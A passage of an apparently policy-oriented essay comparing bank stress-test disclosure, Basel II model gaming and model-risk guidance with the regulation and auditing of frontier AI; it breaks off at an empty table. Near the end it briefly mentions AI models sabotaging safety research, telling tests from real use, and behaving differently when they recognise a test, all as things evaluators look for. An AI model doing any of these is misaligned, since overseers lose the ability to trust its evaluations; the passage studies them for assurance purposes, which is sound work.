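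Suppose that, in the same illustration, failing costs the bank only $0.2 million. The bank then buys any asset with more than a 20% chance of passing. A bad asset has a 25% chance, so secrecy no longer deters the bank from buying it. If the regulator announces the high scores, 90 bad assets get no announcement, and only 15 of those would pass. Their chance of passing falls to about 17%, so the bank does not buy them.

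| What the regulator does | Good assets that pass | Bad assets that pass | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes all scores, passes high and medium | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| Publishes all scores, passes high only | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Keeps scores secret, passes high and medium | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| Keeps scores secret, passes high only | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Keeps scores secret, passes high and two-thirds of medium | 67 | 0 | 67 |
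| Announces high scores, passes high and medium | 80 | 10 | 70 |

Partial disclosure does best here because the alternative, a harder secret test, excludes many good assets. But under partial disclosure the bank also buys the ten bad assets with high scores. In general, partial disclosure is worthwhile if society gains more from the extra caution about unannounced assets than it loses from bad assets announced as passing. This is more likely when failing costs the bank little, when the bank is keen to take risks, or when even the worst assets do limited damage. In the illustration, announcing high scores stops being worthwhile once each bad asset costs society more than about $1.3 million. This limit on harm counts against giving early assurances about AI models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

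The regulator also has to keep its promise to follow the disclosure rule. Once it sees a high score, it would rather stay silent so that the bank remains cautious. If banks expect this, they learn nothing from its silence. Leitner and Williams think a regulator that runs a test every year can plausibly commit to a disclosure rule. A new AI regulator would find this harder because it has no record of past tests.

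Most of this theory concerns which assets a bank buys, but one extension concerns investment in methods. In it, the bank must pay a fixed cost to find out what an asset would be worth in a crisis. The bank will pay only if the regulator's model is secret, because a bank that already knows the test result has no use for the information. Similarly, a developer that knows a model will pass has less reason to pay for an audit of the model's internals.

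Leitner and Williams add that a secret test could also lead the bank to spend money on predicting the result instead of understanding the asset. Publishing the test would then avoid this waste. An AI developer facing a secret test might likewise hire people to guess the questions. Secrecy is therefore most useful when the cheapest way to predict the result is to find out whether the system is safe.

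### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States tried a fully public stress test before the 2008 crisis. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. The rules had to be specific enough for an outsider to run the test and get the same result.

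OFHEO took about ten years to finish the test and began to enforce it in 2002. The test gave companies a very clear criterion. It covered ten years of falling credit quality and large movements in interest rates. OFHEO based the credit losses on loans made in 1983 and 1984 in four southern states where the housing market had done especially badly, and added 30% to the resulting capital requirement to cover management and operational failures.

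It also failed badly. OFHEO still described both companies as adequately capitalised in the summer of 2008. The government took control of them that September and eventually put in about $190 billion.

W. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen examined the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). They found two main faults, each of which led the test to understate the coming losses by a wide margin. OFHEO never updated the equations or their parameters while the rule was in force, although lending changed a great deal, and the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

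Publication may have contributed to the first fault. OFHEO had written the model into a regulation, so changing it meant proposing a new rule, inviting comments and answering them. Barr uses the episode to argue that the Federal Reserve's models would stagnate in the same way. But the slow procedure does not fully explain why OFHEO left the equations unchanged for six years.

The second fault had little to do with publication, because a secret test with the same mild scenario would also have missed the losses. The test was partly just too lenient. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no need to game a test that had become so easy to pass. The case is good evidence that a clear criterion can go out of date even if no one exploits it, but it only weakly supports the claim that publishing a model leads companies to exploit it.

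### German banks and their own risk estimates

Better evidence of gaming comes from Basel II. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig used records of individual loans in Germany, where banks began to use their own models for capital requirements in 2007. Banks switched their loans in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the standard rules. This allowed Behn and colleagues to compare the two groups in the same economic conditions.

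Actual default rates exceeded the banks' predictions by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the banks' own models had higher default rates and losses than loans under the standard rules, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models, which suggests that they knew these borrowers were riskier. This makes it less likely that they underestimated the risk by mistake, as an inexperienced bank might, especially just before a financial crisis. They apparently reported less risk to the regulator than they priced into the loans. The later version of the paper, in the *Journal of Finance* (2022), adds that banks with more to gain from underreporting underreported more.

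Supervisors had approved all these models. The formula was public, but each bank supplied its inputs, and supervisors struggled to tell an optimistic estimate from an honest one. Keeping the formula secret would not have solved this, because any bank could guess that a lower default estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

The banks benefited from their spending on models. They learned enough about their borrowers to charge them different interest rates, and the banks that adopted their own models expanded their lending by taking business from smaller competitors that had not. Basel II therefore probably increased investment in measuring risk, but the regulator did not get the full benefit of the better measurements. Leitner and Williams mention related work by Yaron Leitner and Bilge Yilmaz, which finds that under some conditions it is best to let a bank keep two models, a cruder one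 for the regulator and a more informative one for its own decisions.

AI developers also supply most of the evidence about their own systems. The EU Code of Practice lets them choose their benchmarks and risk tiers. The German findings suggest watching for a gap between what a developer reports and what its staff rely on. For example, a regulator could compare a company's safety report with the limits it places on its employees' use of the model. If the company forbids its staff to let the model run unsupervised on its own computers, the regulator has some reason to doubt a report that the model is safe to run unsupervised elsewhere.

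### The withdrawn approach to operational risk

Banks also face operational risk, the risk of losing money through fraud, mistakes, computer failures and lawsuits. Basel II offered three ways of calculating the capital needed for it. Under the simplest, a bank held capital equal to 15% of its average gross income. Under the most flexible, the Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank could calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor approved.

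The committee specified the result the model had to produce and left the method largely open. A bank had to estimate the annual loss it would exceed in only one year out of a thousand. It had to take account of its own past losses, losses at other banks, hypothetical scenarios and the quality of its controls, but it could decide how to combine them. This was close to a performance-based standard, which advocates of new methods usually prefer.

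Banks responded by investing in the method. They built databases of their losses, ran workshops on how things might go wrong and hired modellers. A group of them had already set up an association, ORX, in 2002 to share loss records anonymously.

Nobody could check the estimates. A single bank would expect one loss above its estimate in a thousand years. Even 100 similar banks would together expect only one in ten years, and nobody could tell from a single event whose model was right. Two similar banks could make different but defensible assumptions about rare losses and arrive at very different amounts of capital. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the approach because it was too complex and its results were not comparable, and in December 2017 it replaced all three methods with one standard formula.

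The banks still got some benefit from what they had spent. In the EU, they could use the approach from 2008 until the new formula took effect in 2025, so an early investor whose model lowered its capital requirements had up to 17 years of that benefit. ORX still collects loss data, and banks can still use scenarios and models to manage their own risks. The new formula lets regulators count a bank's losses over the previous ten years, which would make a good loss database worth keeping, but the EU and the United Kingdom chose to leave past losses out of the calculation. Larger banks there must still record their losses, but a good record does not reduce their capital requirements.

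The models lost most of their regulatory value. A bank that started to build one in 2015 would have had little time to recover the cost, and after 2016 it had almost no reason to start. In the earlier internals audit example, acceptance can be worth $30 million only if it lasts. A method that earns $3 million a year needs more than three years of acceptance to repay a $10 million investment, even before discounting.

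The most serious AI risks resemble these rare bank losses. A developer might claim that the chance of its model causing a catastrophe in a given year is below one in a thousand, and a competitor might reach the same figure with a completely different argument. A regulator that accepted both arguments would have no record of catastrophes to check them against. It could make the arguments easier to compare by requiring every developer to report some of the same measurements, but this would remove some of the flexibility that had encouraged developers to invent their own methods.

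### The Federal Reserve moves towards disclosure

For most of the past 15 years, the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress-test models from the banks. It also judged whether each bank could plan for its capital needs. Each bank used its own models to project its income in the crisis scenario, and supervisors review those models under broad guidance on model risk. If a bank's numbers or planning fell short, the Federal Reserve could stop it from paying dividends as planned.

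Banks complained that because they could not predict the outcome, they asked to pay smaller dividends and held more capital than they otherwise would have. Calfee and Craswell's analysis predicts this overcompliance in companies that fear a costly failure. According to Barr, the stress test also contributed directly to large banks becoming much better at measuring and managing their own risks. These banks more than doubled their capital, from about 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more, though other reforms were raising capital requirements in the same period, so the test does not explain the whole increase. Still, the improvement in risk management is an example of companies investing in their own methods when the criteria were unclear and failure had real consequences.

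Secrecy did not stop gaming altogether. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These "macro hedges" were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little real protection, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them as a recession approached and their price soared. Banks could do this without knowing the Federal Reserve's equations, as long as they knew roughly what the scenario would look like. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

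In 2019, under its *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models*, the Federal Reserve began to publish more about its models' equations and to show how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. In 2020 it gave up its power to block a bank's dividends over poor planning, which banks had called subjective. Leitner and Williams warn that even the 2019 disclosures could lead banks to copy the hypothetical portfolios, because banks could predict how the test would treat those portfolios. Many banks would then hold the same assets and suffer the same losses.

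Banks still wanted the full models. On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would publish them and invite comments, but bank trade associations sued it that month anyway. They argued that it should propose its models and scenarios for public comment before they affected banks' capital. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of bank supervision, later said that it had made the commitment "in an effort to avoid litigation" (Federal Reserve, 2025).

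Two detailed proposals followed on 24 October 2025. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), one invited comments on the models and on a process for consulting the public about each year's scenarios and any material change to the models. The other covered the 2026 scenarios. Bowman argued that regulated firms should face "clearly articulated and transparent rules". Her colleague Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expected disclosure to build confidence in the test's fairness and to draw comments that would improve the models.

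Waller's second reason is a real advantage of publication, because outsiders may find errors that officials have missed. Leitner and Williams leave it out, since the regulator in their theory cannot learn from the bank's comments. However, the comments will be a biased sample of the errors, because a bank has a strong incentive to report errors that raise its capital requirement and no incentive to report those that lower it.

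Barr (2025) raised this point among ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He thought banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, and would make their balance sheets look better around the time of the test. He also expected the annual consultation to slow down improvements and overstretch the staff. His objections also included that the Federal Reserve could not make the details secret again if disclosure proved to be a mistake.

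Barr's objection about risk management is the most relevant to investment in methods. He argued that once banks can run the Federal Reserve's models themselves, they will spend less on their own models and concentrate on the conditions that might appear in the test. Several banks could then miss the same danger, a problem he called a "model monoculture". This agrees with the extension of Leitner and Williams's theory, in which a bank stops paying for its own information after publication. Neither Barr's argument nor the theory includes an estimate of how much spending would fall. A bank is unlikely to stop spending altogether, because it also needs good models to set prices and avoid bad loans, as the German banks did.

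The proposal changed the models as well as publishing them, and Barr's largest number measures the effect of the changes. He calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The new models would have made the test more lenient even if they had stayed secret. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its income model to offset much of the effect. Barr doubted the offset would last, partly because the income model would rely on banks' own estimates, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic.

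Barr preferred to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Fixed rules would set the buffers instead, at a level high enough to make up the difference. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models private and vary its scenarios to look for hidden weaknesses, while banks would still know how much capital they needed. Barr acknowledged that fixed rules fit each bank's particular risks less closely.

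The change to a public process soon caused a delay. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented again and said the stagnation he had predicted was "occurring today". A single pause during a reform is weak evidence of permanent stagnation, but the pause did leave banks with requirements that no longer reflected their latest risks.

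The board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Barr voted against them. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the rules closely follow the proposals. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. It will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028 so that the average uses only models the public has had a chance to comment on. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

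The averaging should help banks plan even if the models remain hard to predict, since a surprising result will move the requirement only half as far in the first year. It also weakens the test's response to new dangers, because half of each requirement will come from the previous year's result.

The Federal Reserve (2026) used largely unchanged models in the 2026 test while it reviewed the comments, so the fact that all the large banks passed and then announced record payments to shareholders is not evidence that they gamed the new models. More evidence will be available after the new buffers take effect in 2027. If banks start to buy more of the assets on which the published models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do, Barr's warning about gaming will have been right.

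## Do broad principles make room for new methods? Evidence from bank model supervision

Outside capital formulas and stress tests, banks use models to decide who gets a loan, price securities and spot fraud. American supervisors do not prescribe how to test these models. Since 2011 they have mostly relied on broad principles, so banks have had 15 years to invent new ways of showing that a model works, or to stay with the old ones.

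### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was a joint product with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It concerned model risk, the harm that follows when a bank bases decisions on a model that is wrong or that it misuses. Banks were to manage this risk in three ways:

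- **Sound development:** The bank states what the model is for, checks the data and tests whether the model is accurate and stable.
- **Independent validation:** People with no stake in the result examine the model's design, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what actually happened.
- **Governance:** The board and senior managers set policies, keep a list of all the bank's models, and require enough documentation for an outsider to understand them.

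The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means criticism by objective, informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed.

SR 11-7 required no particular test or level of accuracy. Each bank chose its own thresholds and was supposed to fix or replace a model that kept missing them. The guidance also left open how to judge the design of a model that nobody can follow. With a traditional credit scorecard, a validator can read the weight on each input and check that missed payments raise the predicted risk. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs through thousands of small decision trees, with no short list of weights to read. Like the AI developer considering an internals audit, a bank that wanted to use such a model had to find another kind of evidence and hope that its examiner would accept it.

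### How principles became expectations

An examiner who finds a bank's validation weak can issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal criticism that management has to address. Banks generally must keep these findings confidential. A bank therefore relies on its own inspections, consultants and former examiners it hires to learn what satisfies examiners. Unlike a device maker, which can study earlier FDA approvals, a bank cannot look up how another bank got a new method accepted.

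Broad principles can turn into fixed rules in these conditions. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year to check that it was working and that the existing validation was sufficient, which is less work than validating the model again. Yet in 2025 the OCC had to explain that its guidance does not "require community banks to perform annual model validation", and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the passage. According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the agency was correcting earlier misinterpretations, and it promised that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models if the frequency suited its risks. Black saw general principles acquire precise meanings in British finance. In this case the precise meaning was also wrong, and banks that followed it spent money repeating familiar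 checks.

The guidance never had the force of law, and in 2021 the banking agencies adopted rules under which examiners would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The confusion about annual validation continued for another four years, so telling companies that a document is optional may do little to change how they treat it.

### The 2026 revision

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The new text mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It drops the annual review and lets the timing of validation depend on the model. It also judges validation by its rigour, regardless of how the bank is organised. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it,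 provided the bank limits or closely monitors the model's use. Departing from the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor model management.

One sentence directly concerns new methods. It states that a validator judging a model's design may find "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" more practical than studying the model's theory. Bank staff can cite this sentence when an examiner questions their evidence.

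However, a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts on a user's behalf. The agencies excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The one document that mentions this general kind of evidence therefore does not cover the frontier models that an internals audit would examine. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks using these models are still subject to ordinary supervisory expectations about risk management. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

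The revision changed stringency and clarity at the same time. Banks now face lighter demands for most models and have a plainer statement of what happens if they depart from the guidance, but they have less detail about what good validation involves. If they adopt more machine-learning models over the next few years, it will be hard to say which change was responsible.

Examiners began asking about AI before criteria were set. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that they were raising it in routine examinations by June 2026. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

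The OCC (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, intended mainly for generative and agentic systems. It has 16 components, including testing, human oversight and control of suppliers. It suggests ranking systems by the harm they could do, regardless of how sophisticated they are. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and tells examiners to use their judgement.

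Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells the law firm's clients that the framework creates no expectations for banks but offers insight into what examiners may consider. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) A cautious bank will probably prepare an answer on all 16 components anyway.

The OCC has also tried to make examiners more predictable. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) revised its manuals and, with another agency, issued a rule on when examiners may make formal criticisms, to give banks "greater clarity, consistency and certainty". This could help a bank with an unusual method more than further guidance on models would, because the bank's main fear is an unexpected criticism.

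### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has its own version, *SS1/23* (2023). The guidance took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its five principles resemble SR 11-7's but apply "regardless of technology". The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

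The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023) records what 26 respondents thought of the draft. Seven found the principle on ranking models by importance too prescriptive, and some objected to detailed instructions on how to escalate problems. The PRA loosened the principle and deleted three clauses from the instructions. On AI, respondents broadly agreed that the principles were sufficient, but one thought practical examples of how to explain a machine-learning model might help. Companies seem to want freedom in how they organise themselves, which they understand better than the regulator does, and guidance on technical problems they have not solved.

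Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) held a similar consultation on its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. In its cover letter, OSFI answered 35 comments, many of them requests for clarity, and made no specific revision in response to 12 of the 35. When institutions asked how often to review their models, OSFI replied that this depends on the risk rating, which institutions assign themselves. They also asked when a model that keeps learning has changed enough to need fresh approval, and OSFI told them to set their own criteria. OSFI removed several unclear terms, such as "model risk drivers", from the final text instead of defining them.

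The institutions had asked for three years to prepare, but OSFI noted that many had started on the reforms while the guideline was still a draft. A list of models or a better-staffed validation team is useful under almost any version of the guideline, which may explain why these institutions did not use their option to wait for the final text. The letter does not show whether any of them paid for a new validation technique that early.

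| Guidance | Who it mainly applies to | What counts as a model | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2011 | All banks the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Methods that produce quantitative estimates | Not mentioned |
| US, 2026 | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Complex methods that produce quantitative estimates | Excluded |
| UK, SS1/23 | Banks with approved capital models | Also methods with qualitative output | Covered like other technology |
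| Canada, E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Any technique, including AI, that turns input data into results | Covered, in proportion to risk |

### What banks did with the freedom

Credit models are a good test of these principles because lenders make more money when they predict defaults better. If banks still avoided using machine learning in these models, they must have had a reason other than a lack of benefit.

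In *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 72% of responding firms were using or developing machine learning, counting all purposes. Almost half said some regulation constrained them, and a quarter of those blamed a lack of clarity, so only about one firm in eight gave unclear regulation as an obstacle. More firms complained about old computer systems.

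Later discussions are consistent with this. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), firms thought the PRA's principles gave them "sufficient space to innovate". Most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, according to a Bank of England letter reproduced on regalert.today. TLT's *Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI innovation* reports that firms responding to a 2022 discussion paper similarly found broadly no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely.

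All of this evidence comes from what firms told their own supervisor. A bank that wants to avoid detailed rules has good reason to praise the existing principles, and little reason to tell an examiner that examiners are unpredictable.

Firms were less comfortable when they discussed their own staff. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* notes that banks' internal risk departments were still cautious about AI, and that firms doubted whether their current model risk management could cope with it. When the PRA (2025) brought together 21 firms that October, its agenda set aside 80 minutes for their difficulties and the guidance they needed. The same month, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) held a discussion among heads of model risk from ten British banks and building societies, and reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in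 how firms listed, monitored and validated models. Oliver Wyman sells help with such problems, but its account agrees with QA Financial's. Even under a permissive regulator, a bank's own validators can turn down a new technique because they will have to defend it at the next examination.

British banks had also been slow to pay for this work before SS1/23. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) describes poor model submissions and a "general reluctance to invest" in the departments responsible. KPMG also sells such services. If KPMG is right, banks did little with their freedom when they were not under pressure, which supports the argument that demand for evidence matters more than clarity.

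### Where banks avoided machine learning

Banks have used machine learning more readily in models they run on their own authority than in models a supervisor must approve. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, examined this in its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021), which covers the models banks use to calculate capital for credit risk. The paper drew on a 2019 survey by the Institute of International Finance, a bank trade body. Banks commonly used machine learning to make and price loans and to monitor borrowers afterwards, but avoided it for capital requirements, stress tests and provisions for losses. Regulatory requirements were seen as an obstacle because complex models are harder to interpret and explain.

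Banks with much the same technology and data therefore behaved differently when they had to convince an official. This is the strongest evidence that banks choose familiar models to please supervisors, but it does not show that they do so because supervisors are unpredictable. Capital models face stricter legal requirements, and a bank needs permission for each material change, so a model that it often retrains is hard to keep approved. A bank could know exactly what its supervisor wanted and still decide that machine learning was not worth the effort.

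The authority responded with principles. It recommended that staff and managers understand the models well enough for their roles, and that banks avoid complexity unless it significantly improves prediction. A bank still has to guess how large an improvement its supervisor will consider significant.

### The duty to explain a refusal

American lenders also face a much more definite requirement. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from this requirement, so a lender cannot use a model if it cannot give accurate reasons for the model's decisions. The law does not specify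 how the lender must find those reasons.

Several methods appeared. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published in 2017. Suppose the average applicant has a 5% predicted risk of default and one applicant has 12%. SHAP divides the seven-percentage-point difference among the inputs, perhaps four points for missed payments, two for high card balances and one for a short credit history. To calculate the shares, it adds the inputs in every possible order, or approximates doing so, and averages how much each input changes the prediction. The lender can then report the inputs with the largest shares as reasons.

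Others built models that are easier to explain from the start. The credit bureau Equifax developed a neural network in which the score can move in only one direction as each input rises, so that a missed payment can never raise an applicant's score. At Wells Fargo, the staff who checked models also developed new ones. Joel Vaughan, Agus Sudjianto and colleagues published *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* in 2018, and members of the group later helped create PiML, a free toolbox for building and testing interpretable models.

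Wells Fargo's experience is close to what advocates of broad principles hope for. SR 11-7 required banks to employ competent, independent validators, and Wells Fargo's team used its expertise to develop new methods that no regulator had specified. But the team put much of its effort into models whose workings a person can follow. Such models can be accurate, and they are also the easiest to defend to an examiner.

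These tools are now widely used. In the 2024 edition of the British survey, 81% of firms that used AI reported using some method of explaining it, and 64% used Shapley values, the technique behind SHAP. Academic researchers did much of the inventing, for purposes well beyond banking, so the figures are stronger evidence that banks and insurers adopted new methods than that supervision prompted investment in developing them.

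### Whether the explanations are accurate

A lender can satisfy the law's wording with reasons that are plausible but wrong. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), the American research organisation FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test tools that explain a credit model's predictions. They built models of varying complexity from credit bureau data, then applied tools from seven companies and free ones such as SHAP. They asked whether each tool identified inputs that drove a model's predictions, whether different tools agreed, and whether the answers would help a lender comply with the law.

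Some tools reliably found important inputs, even in complex models. None did best at every task, and a tool's performance depended heavily on how people used it. Different tools also gave different reasons for rejecting the same applicant, partly because many items in a credit report are correlated. For example, someone with high card balances often has several cards near their limits, and a tool may give either as the reason. Both reasons could be defensible, so a regulator that wanted to check accuracy would have to decide what counts as a right answer.

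This was a better test than any survey of banks because it measured what the tools did. Its results also explain why a validator might hesitate, since the tools worked but nobody had set a standard for how well they needed to work.

### What a regulator should ask to have explained

*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by Blattner, Spiess and Scott Nelson, models the regulator's side of the problem. In the model, a lender knows its algorithm fully, but the regulator can take in only a limited description of it, and their aims differ somewhat. The regulator chooses whether to allow complex algorithms at all and, if so, which facts about them to demand.

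A regulator could allow only models simple enough to understand completely. In the theory, this is wasteful if complex models predict much better and the two sides' aims are not too far apart. But the gain from allowing complex models depends on what the regulator asks for. If it asks for a summary of how the algorithm behaves on average, which is what standard explanation tools provide, it will usually miss the problem.

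Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 1,000 belong to a minority group. A new model approves 100 fewer people from that group and 100 more from everyone else. The overall approval rate is unchanged, and a summary of the most important inputs might look much the same as before, but approval rates for each group would reveal the change. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess therefore recommend that the regulator ask about the specific way the lender's interests are likely to diverge from the public's, for example by creating racial disparities or making too many risky loans.

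In a test on consumer credit data, complex models under targeted oversight did better than simple, transparent ones by both the lender's standard and the regulator's. The data were real but the regulation was simulated, so the results cannot show how actual lenders would respond, or whether they would find ways around targeted oversight.

The argument suggests that a clear criterion might specify the result a bank must show and leave the method open. If a regulator only says "explain your model", the bank doesn't know what would be enough, and if the regulator requires a particular explanation tool, the tool may measure the wrong thing. A requirement to show that two specified groups with similar finances get similar decisions is definite, and the bank can choose how to meet it. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. An internals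 audit might help to answer that, but the regulator wouldn't have to require one.

### Room for new methods, within limits

The evidence suggests that broad principles left room for new validation methods, at least for models that banks could adopt without prior approval. Explanation tools spread, Wells Fargo's validators invented their own, and few British firms named unclear regulation as an obstacle. Outsiders can see the tools' spread and Wells Fargo's publications, but the claim that supervision did not hinder new methods rests almost entirely on what firms told their regulators.

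The rival view, that unpredictable examiners pushed banks towards familiar models, is strongest for capital models and for the caution of internal risk departments. Online lenders such as Upstart, which are not banks, built their businesses on machine-learning credit models in the 2010s, while many banks kept their scorecards. These lenders had the same duty to explain refusals but, unlike the banks they worked with, were not regularly examined under SR 11-7. That difference seems to support the rival view, but the lenders also had no old computer systems to replace and needed a new technique to compete with established lenders. Comparing banks that had consistent examiners with banks that did not would be a much better test, but outsiders cannot do this because examination findings are confidential.

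Lenders also had two reasons to pay for explanation tools regardless of how regulators wrote their principles. Better credit models raise profits, and the law forbids lenders from using one without giving reasons for its decisions. An AI developer can already sell its best model without explaining what happens inside it, so the same freedom to choose methods would give it much less reason to invest in auditing the model's internals.

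## What AI developers have funded without settled criteria

AI developers have funded several new assurance methods, including something close to the internals audit, so official acceptance is not their only reason to pay for such methods. In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing how it had tested its model Claude Opus 4.6. Staff had experimented with three ways of looking inside the network as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Attribution graphs trace the internal steps that led to a particular output. Sparse autoencoders split activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas.

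No regulator had told Anthropic how much weight it would give the results. But Anthropic did this work itself, while the team in the example came from outside and had to be paid, trusted and given access.

### Which methods spread

Tests for dangerous capabilities have spread furthest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) identifies at least 12 companies with a written policy for testing and controlling their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025. Most of these policies set capability levels that trigger stronger protections. The tests have affected what companies do. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap"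 in benchmark scores, and the company held that model back from general release.

The tests have also become more specialised. In July 2026, Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Opus 5 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether an altered virus shell, of a kind used in gene therapy, would still package its genetic material. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 specifies such tests.

Outside evaluation has grown too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that tests by METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with the company's own assessment of its newest models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute. They had the models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, looked for attempts to sabotage safety research, and checked whether the models could tell the simulation from real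 use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered that month to go further and place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would have a right to publish, though Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) collected objections from people who know auditing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. He would also rather have access to people than to a million documents.

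Nobody has settled what a rigorous audit involves. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that many existing approaches lack concrete standards for judging a system, and that accreditation of auditors has barely begun. They built their own assurance process and tried it on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation system, which are both quite different from a frontier model.

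Developers have adopted safety cases less evenly. Several leading developers refer to them in their policies, and some use a safety case or an equivalent analysis to justify their safeguards once a model reaches a set level of capability. But Bengio and colleagues call adoption across the industry "inconsistent". They cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice. Other research they cite found that even leading firms often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents.

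Anthropic's risk reports are a partial exception. They assess each threat in turn and reach an overall level of risk. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A safety argument is more credible if its conclusion changes when the evidence gets worse, although Anthropic still chose the scale and did the assessment itself.

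### What the spending figures show

Nobody outside the companies can say how much they spend on AI safety methods. The length of their system cards is a crude substitute. According to two reviews on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 4.5* and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's cards grew from about 150 pages for Opus 4.5 to 319 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" by comparison. This suggests that effort varies widely when no common criterion exists, but a company can spend little on a long card or run expensive tests and publish only a few paragraphs about them.

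The money that outsiders can see comes mostly from governments and donors:

| Figure | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
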